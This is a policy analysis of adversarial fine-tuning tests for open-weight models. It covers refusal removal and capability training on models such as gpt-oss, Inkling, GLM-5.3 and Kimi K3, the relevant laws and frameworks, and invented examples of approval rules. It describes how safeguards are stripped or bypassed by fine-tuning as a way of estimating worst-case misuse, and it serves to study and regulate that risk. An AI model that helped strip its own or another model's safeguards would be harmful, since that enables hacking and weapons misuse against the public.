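Casper and colleagues checked how often developers of open-weight models report tests like OpenAI's. They looked at the most popular language model released in 2025 by each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The list included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Six of the ten developers wrote at least a sentence about selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a model after tampering with it.

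The survey stops in October 2025 and covers only what developers documented. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run a test without mentioning it. They also suggest that developers may not be using these methods, or that the methods may still be too immature. Incentives probably also play a part, because a high score gives a company a reason to withhold a model it wants to release, and few customers would reward it for a low one.

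### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

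Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without its safeguards. The study covered refusal removal only. The company did not publish the variants' scores, the budget or a detailed method. It did publish safety scores for the model as built, such as 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Those scores depend largely on the refusals that the fine-tuning was meant to remove.

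The conclusion may well be right. Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model of its time, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat it on most of the reasoning and coding tests in the model card. Removing refusals may also have been enough to reveal most of the danger, as it was when combined with web browsing in OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss. But outsiders can't check either point for Inkling's hazardous skills without the scores. The conclusion is also about marginal risk, so it would hold even if Inkling were dangerous, as long as other downloadable models were about as dangerous. An authority deciding whether to allow a larger training run would also want to know the absolute risk.

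The company was more cautious with its next model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it launched the model on 5 November with closed weights and planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Customers could already fine-tune the model through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, but could not yet download the result. This stage lets a developer watch what people try to train a model to do while it can still cut them off. But a week leaves little time to learn from this, and an attacker who knows that the weights are coming has good reason to wait.

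Outside researchers could do some of the missing work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. That would pay for refusal removal and modest capability training, but is far below the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and that during that time only selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

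The restrictions were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks of private access can help defenders repair software before attackers get the model, but it does not make the model harder to modify afterwards. Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the released model's safeguards with simple techniques.

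Z.ai has not reported an adversarial fine-tuning test of GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model's scores on hacking benchmarks but no results for a modified version. The licence allows users to fine-tune the model. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a security review is compulsory only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A small team that retrains the model on rented chips would therefore not need a review.

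GLM-5.3 does, however, provide some unplanned evidence about capability training. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training. Axios reports that this included practice on hacking tasks. The model card gives these scores:

| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on a browser component) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
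| ExploitGym (tasks solved within two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 |

The largest gains were in building attacks, although Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out that the model still trailed the best closed models there.

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, its score barely changed. Z.ai's much broader post-training more than doubled the score on ExploitBench and more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved. The gpt-oss result is therefore less likely to reflect a general limit on how much further training can improve hacking ability, although the two models are very different. Z.ai's model card does not give the cost of the post-training, so it is unclear whether the attacker OpenAI had in mind could have afforded anything similar. But a tester examining GLM-5.2 in July with a few hundred puzzles could easily have concluded that it had little left to gain.

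### Kimi K3 and the government institutes

Governments now test some open-weight models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the weights became public. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came faster. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, while it was still possible to stop the release of the weights.

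UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

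The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot served it and do not mention any fine-tuning. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed the scores very little, but capability training might have changed them a great deal. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made from K3 with far more post-training, later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges.

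The July assessment therefore measured K3 reasonably well as it was then, but was a poor guide to what it could do after further training. Moonshot has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so K3.1 Pro does not show what an attacker could have achieved with a few million dollars. Only a fine-tuning test with a stated budget could have estimated that. To run one before the release, the institutes would have needed either the weights or a way to train the model on Moonshot's computers.

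OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests on the gpt-oss-safeguard models. It is unclear whether Mistral ran such tests on Large 4 before releasing the weights in October 2026, or whether Amazon ran them on Ergo before releasing it on 1 December.

### What the laws and codes require

The main rules that might call for adversarial fine-tuning are the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. NIST has issued guidance, and members of the US Congress have made three major proposals.

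| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Is adversarial fine-tuning required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not named; the Act requires "adversarial testing" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Named as an example, and implied for open weights |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Implied at most |
| NIST guidance on misuse | Voluntary | No; the guidance treats fine-tuning as a risk to consider |
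| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Probably a matter for the new regulator |

#### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". "Adversarial testing" often means adversarial prompting, so a developer could argue that it had complied without changing the model's weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

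The code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to minimise "under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out all that a model can do. They can do this through methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, better tools and more computing time for each answer. Their efforts must at least match what people likely to misuse the model could realistically do.

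That last condition matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. A signatory would struggle to justify a test of such a model that left fine-tuning out. If the weights stay closed and the developer sells no fine-tuning, the same condition might require only good prompts and a helpful-only model, unless the scenarios include theft of the weights. The code sets no budget and leaves open whether testers should try to teach the model new skills, so a developer could remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars and report that it had used fine-tuning.

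The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, but Z.ai and Moonshot were not on the first list of signatories. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but they can show that they do in another way. Signatories report their results to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so Mistral or Amazon could have run a fine-tuning test and reported it only to the AI Office.

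#### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but they can choose which tests to use. The law counts compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the FLOP threshold, but it does not require developers to use fine-tuning as a test.

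The law can still have an indirect effect, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promised adversarial fine-tuning and then skipped it could face a fine. The risk of a fine makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to explain how their testing dealt with changes others might make to a model after training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

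In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increases the risk of serious harm. That would be difficult to test without some fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which at most implies a need for fine-tuning.

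The compute thresholds create another gap. The model with the best-documented adversarial fine-tuning test, gpt-oss, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. That is below both thresholds, at half the EU's default and a twentieth of California's.

#### NIST and Congress

NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, is voluntary and does not make a fine-tuning test a condition for release. It treats fine-tuning as one way people could adapt a model for harm and advises developers to account for such changes. The guidance could matter more if regulators adopted it, and SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks.

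According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

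None of these powers depends on a particular kind of test. Unless the final text names adversarial fine-tuning, developers would probably have to allow it only if the regulator chose it. SAFE AI's evaluators would be best placed to run such a test on a closed model, because they would already work inside the company. That draft also comes closest to requiring approval for more capable models, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

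### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities. All three frameworks account for attackers who get more out of a model than an ordinary user would, but they differ in how clearly they mention fine-tuning.

OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about open weights. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under the 2025 version, testers should approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model, using a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best available tools. They should also adjust their methods to the access attackers will have, and the framework gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. The gpt-oss test was consistent with this policy. For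 a closed model, the same policy implies testing a helpful-only version.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 went further for closed models, on the assumption that thieves might take the weights. It told testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". The minimum was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In 2026, the company tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on biology but did not report any attempt to train the model to be better at it.

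Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the least specific. It says the company tries to give models "scaffolding and other augmentations" during tests, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but a developer could follow this wording without doing any. The omission matters because Google also publishes open-weight models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in Google's report on one of them, Gemma 3.

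### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The clearest demand for adversarial fine-tuning tests comes from the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues write there that worst-case tests using adversarial fine-tuning "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release". They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

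The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can fully release a model in the green zone, which requires that the risk stay broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The developer should stage or restrict access to models in the yellow zone, and suspend or postpone the release of those in the red zone. Testing should be most intensive, and include an outside audit, when an open-weight model would be more capable than the best closed ones.

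Most of this concerns release, but Tse and colleagues recommend that before training a model, developers estimate how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards and consider this when choosing its size. An approval test for more capable models would need a similar forecast, but it would have to cover new skills as well as refusals.

The framework does not set a budget for the attacker or a score that a model must stay below. It recommends a "holistic judgment" that also considers how well society could withstand the harm. METR had already pressed OpenAI for clearer criteria when OpenAI called its own process holistic. The framework also overstates what the tests can establish by claiming that tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. A fine-tuning score is only a lower bound on what better fine-tuning could achieve, and a developer that treated it as an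 upper bound might put a model in the green zone too early.

Z.ai's involvement matters because few developers of leading open-weight models have endorsed such a test. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, although Z.ai has published no adversarial fine-tuning results for that model. Z.ai did not break a promise, because the release came more than two months before the framework. Its next major open-weight model will better show whether the company follows its own advice.

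## How could an approval rule use the result?

An authority could use a worst-case score to decide on approval in at least four ways. It could set a fixed ceiling, limit how far the score may exceed that of existing models, set a minimum for the resources needed to restore a skill the developer removed, or require stronger protection as the score rises. A fixed ceiling is the hardest to weaken over time. Comparison with existing models makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it is a weak basis for approving a larger one. Under any of these rules, the authority would also have to estimate how much more dangerous the next model will be, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

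### One model under four rules

In this invented example, a developer has trained model M and wants permission to train a larger model, N. Testers fine-tune M and score it out of 100 on a hazardous biology skill. The authority's threshold, T, is 60. Testers never find everything, so the authority adds a margin, m, of 5 points to their best score, L. It approves only if

L + m ≤ T

The testers also fine-tune the best open-weight model that anyone can already download, which comes from a rival company.

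| Attacker's budget | M's best score (L) | L + m | Rival's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 35 | 40 | 33 |
| $50,000 | 46 | 51 | 43 |
| $2 million | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| $5 million | 57 | 62 | 54 |

M just passes against an attacker with $2 million and fails against one with $5 million. The four rules give these answers for two of the budgets:

| Rule | Attacker with $50,000 | Attacker with $5 million |
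|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 60 | Approve | Refuse |
| At most 10 points above the rival | Approve | Approve |
| Restoring the skill must cost more than the attacker has | Approve | Refuse |
| Higher scores require stronger protection | Approve | Approve if the weights stay closed and well guarded |

The margin should cover the gap between what the testers found and the true worst case. Ideally the authority would set it by checking how far later teams had beaten the original testers on earlier models. That record doesn't exist yet, because OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the only one of its kind with published scores. The first margins would therefore be guesses. Tse and colleagues want a more cautious margin for open-weight models, since a developer can't add protection after release and nobody knows how long the built-in safeguards will last. With a margin of 15, M would fail even against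 the $50,000 attacker.

### A fixed ceiling

Under a fixed ceiling, the authority approves the next step whenever L + m is at most 60, regardless of what other models can do. If it is guarding against a $5 million attacker, it does not approve M's developer for that step, even though the rival's model is nearly as dangerous and already public.

Other hazardous industries use fixed limits on harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on capability instead, which leaves out who might attack and how well society could cope.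 A ceiling of 60 is of little use for limiting harm without evidence of what a person can do with a model that scores 60.

Tse and colleagues would let the threshold depend on society's defences, so a score that is too high today might become acceptable once, for example, all DNA suppliers check the sequences that customers order. An authority could raise T for that reason, but should do so before it sees the scores.

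The formula's main weakness is that it rewards poor testing, because every point the testers miss helps the developer. A developer could use a weak training recipe or stop training early. The authority could counter this by linking the margin to the quality of the test. It might set the margin at 5 points if the score has levelled off and an outside team can't get a higher one, and at 20 points otherwise. Thorough testing would then help the developer as long as it raised the score by less than 15 points.

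A developer could also submit its model too early. Post-training alone turned Moonshot AI's K3 into K3.1 Pro and raised its score on the company's hacking test from 33.3% to 81.0%. A company that expected such an increase could have K3 tested, get it approved and do the post-training afterwards. The authority should therefore require a test of the most capable version the developer has, released or not, and a new test after any large round of post-training.

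### A limit on marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A marginal rule replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on those models. If R is the rival's best score and d is the largest increase the authority will accept, the condition becomes

L + m ≤ R + d

With d = 10, the limit against a $5 million attacker is 64, so M passes with 62. The margin belongs only on M's side, because M looks safer than it is if testers miss something in it. Missing something in the rival makes M look worse by comparison, which errs on the side of caution.

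#### The case for comparison

If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, keeping M off the same websites protects few people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours limits on the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Ziosi and colleagues describe a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing risks is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

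Developers already justify releases by comparing a new model with existing ones. According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Thinking Machines Lab justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with existing open-weight models. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Lambert similarly thinks that an accidental release of Anthropic's hacking model in April would have looked more like an acceleration of the risk than a sudden jump.

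#### The case against it

Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other models, but they warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels even if no single release is a clear jump. In the invented example, M's measured score may exceed the rival's by up to d − m, or 5 points. If developers keep publishing models at that limit, the best open-weight score rises from 54 to 59, 64, 69 and then 74. All four new models pass the marginal rule but would fail the fixed ceiling.

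*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is less critical but says that companies or regulators must first establish a stable level of tolerable risk. It also notes that better defences could keep the added risk low as models improve, so the danger need not accumulate as fast as scores rise.

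How much a new model adds also depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. On Moonshot's hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points above K3 but 4.7 points below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to figures Constantin reports. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the most dangerous models now available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use.

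The baseline in Moonshot's three-month standard rises as the best closed models improve, so the standard slows the spread of hacking ability without capping the level that eventually spreads. It may not slow the spread much either, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag about twice as long as the standard requires.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can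 judge the added risk well. A second dangerous model adds misuse risk unless attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues also fear that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone.

The argument for comparison is even weaker when the decision is whether to approve N. If the rival's model is as dangerous as M, that may be a reason to let people download M, but it doesn't suggest that N would add little danger, because N should be more capable than both.

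A developer could exploit the rule by choosing a favorable baseline, waiting for a competitor to publish something dangerous, or publishing its own model first and counting it as part of the baseline. The authority could prevent this by fixing the baseline on the day the halt began, but R would then be a constant and the rule would be a fixed ceiling of 64.

### A minimum cost of recovery

A recovery-cost rule starts from a developer's claim that it removed a hazardous skill, for example by filtering the training data. The authority approves the next step if restoring the skill would cost more than a set minimum.

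Suppose M's developer filtered out hazardous biology. The testers had to spend more than $2 million to push M's score past 55 (the threshold minus the margin). The authority would approve if its minimum were $1 million and refuse if it were $5 million.

For any given budget, this minimum-cost rule gives the same answer as the fixed ceiling. More money never lowers the best score, so a budget of B cannot push the score past 55 exactly when doing so costs more than B. Stating the result in money lets everyone see when an approval will go out of date. If a dollar buys 2.1 times as much computing each year as the year before, work that costs $2 million today will cost about $950,000 next year, and an approval based on a $1 million minimum would lapse within the year.

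The rule needs a fixed score as its reference point. If the authority instead set a minimum cost for restoring some share of the lost skill, such as half, a developer could pass by cutting a model's score from 90 to 70 and making the cut almost impossible to undo, even though 70 is well above the ceiling. That requirement would also fail a developer that cut a score from 20 to 10 if fine-tuning restored the skill for $50, even though the original 20 was harmless.

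If the minimum recovery cost were seven figures, the authority would refuse every filtered model with a published recovery cost, because restoring the skill took less than $100 of computing. Larger models might cost more to restore, but for now the rule would approve very few developers who relied on filtering.

A developer could game the rule by removing only the topics the test covers, or by designing a safeguard that resists only the testers' usual training methods. Tse and colleagues warn that current evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Testers would need questions and methods that the developer has not seen. The rule also offers little protection against hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

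### Protection that rises with the score

The authority could also use the score to decide how well a developer must protect its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes similar company frameworks, which set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards.

In the invented example, the conditions might look like this:

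| L + m | Conditions for training N |
|---|---|
| 60 or below | Ordinary security; the developer may publish M's weights |
| Above 60, up to 80 | Closed weights, filters on customers' requests, and security that stops criminal gangs |
| Above 80 | The same filters and closed weights, with security that also stops the most capable states |

M scores 62 against a $5 million attacker, which puts it in the middle row. Its developer can train N but must keep N's weights closed. A company whose business depends on publishing its best models would have to change its business or keep its models at their current size.

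Under this rule, developers whose models are already above a danger threshold can still get approval, but only if they can provide the required protection. A fixed ceiling would exclude them all. Models in the bottom row would be refused today, since Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop attacks by the most capable states.

The authority would have to match the protection to N rather than M, and check it before N's training ends, because thieves could take the new weights as soon as they exist. It would also have to decide what the protection is meant to prevent, since securing the weights does not stop a paying customer who gets past the filters from misusing the model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they depend on a capability score rather than on a particular way of causing harm.

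A developer could meet the conditions on the day of the inspection and stop meeting them afterwards. This could happen without the developer noticing, as it did when Anthropic's biology filters were off for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used. The authority would therefore need to keep inspecting throughout N's training and use, with the power to suspend either. Developers would also lobby for boundaries just above their own scores.

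### From the tested model to the next one

Each of these rules uses a test of M to decide whether to approve N. N could be far more dangerous even if M passes comfortably, so the authority has to forecast N's score.

The simplest forecast extends a trend. Suppose that M took ten times as much compute as its predecessor, which took ten times as much as the model before it. Against a $50,000 attacker, the three models score 22, 34 and 46, so each tenfold increase adds 12 points. If N will use k times as much compute as M, the condition becomes

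L + 12 × log₁₀(k) + m + f ≤ T

Here f is a second margin, for errors in the forecast. With f = 4, k can be at most about 2.6. The test then determines how large the next step may be, which suits a scheme that raises the compute limit gradually. It can also lead to a refusal even when M passes. Against a $2 million attacker, M's score and the first margin already add up to 60, which leaves no room for an increase.

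A trend is only useful while developers keep training models in much the same way. K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so a forecast based on the compute for the main training run would have predicted no change. But K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test, and K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher. With a threshold of 60%, an authority would have needed margins totalling more than 26.7 points to refuse K3, and 47.7 points to cover the whole increase. However, K3 was tested without adversarial fine-tuning, which might have revealed part of the increase in advance.

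Moonshot itself was better placed to predict this. The company says that additional reinforcement learning gave "stable, predictable returns", and Maier reports that hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. An authority with access to scores from during training could have extrapolated that trend instead of relying on a single data point from the public K3.

Performance on tasks with many steps is especially hard to forecast from the final result alone. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task only 11% of the time, if the steps are independent. A fairly small improvement, to 95% per step, would raise that to 60%. Testers should therefore record progress on each step and base their forecasts on it.

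The authority can reduce its dependence on forecasts by approving N's training in stages. The developer might pause each time the training compute doubled, let testers fine-tune a saved copy, and continue only if the copy passed. A partly trained model has not yet had its post-training, so testers would have to do some of it themselves to avoid underestimating the finished model. It would also help to test small models built with N's planned data and methods, to see whether they depart from the earlier trend.

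N needs its own full test after it is finished and before the developer applies for another step. The authority should also order a retest before anyone publishes the weights, and whenever an outside group beats the testers' score by more than the margin m, which would prove that m was too small. Under a marginal rule, a change in the baseline would also be a reason to reassess N.

### Who sets the threshold and who runs the test?

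A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer can't move it after seeing the score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before deciding on a release. But each company still chooses how much risk it accepts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. For example, OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, which METR asked to see, are unpublished.

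At an approval gate, the authority should set the threshold, T, itself. Before testing starts, it should publish T, the margins, the attacker budget and the skills to be tested, keeping only the exact questions secret. If T later proves too strict or too lax, the authority can change it for the next application without reopening the current one.

Two teams should do the fine-tuning. The developer's staff know the model and have the best training methods, while an outside team has no stake in a low score. The authority could use the higher of the two results. The outside team would need the model's weights or a way to run its own training on the developer's computers.

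METR's review of the gpt-oss test is only a partial model for review under an approval rule. METR could question OpenAI's methods, but it did not do the fine-tuning itself and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

An approval scheme would need to guarantee the outside team's access by law, including enough computing time to fine-tune the developer's strongest model. It would also need to let the authority decide the scope and set a deadline for any redactions the developer requests, so that the developer could not hold back an unfavourable report until after the decision.

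The SAFE AI draft in Congress proposes basing evaluators inside the company, which would make the test even more reliable. They would know whether the company had a more capable model than the one it submitted, and they could see how hard its team had tried to raise the score.
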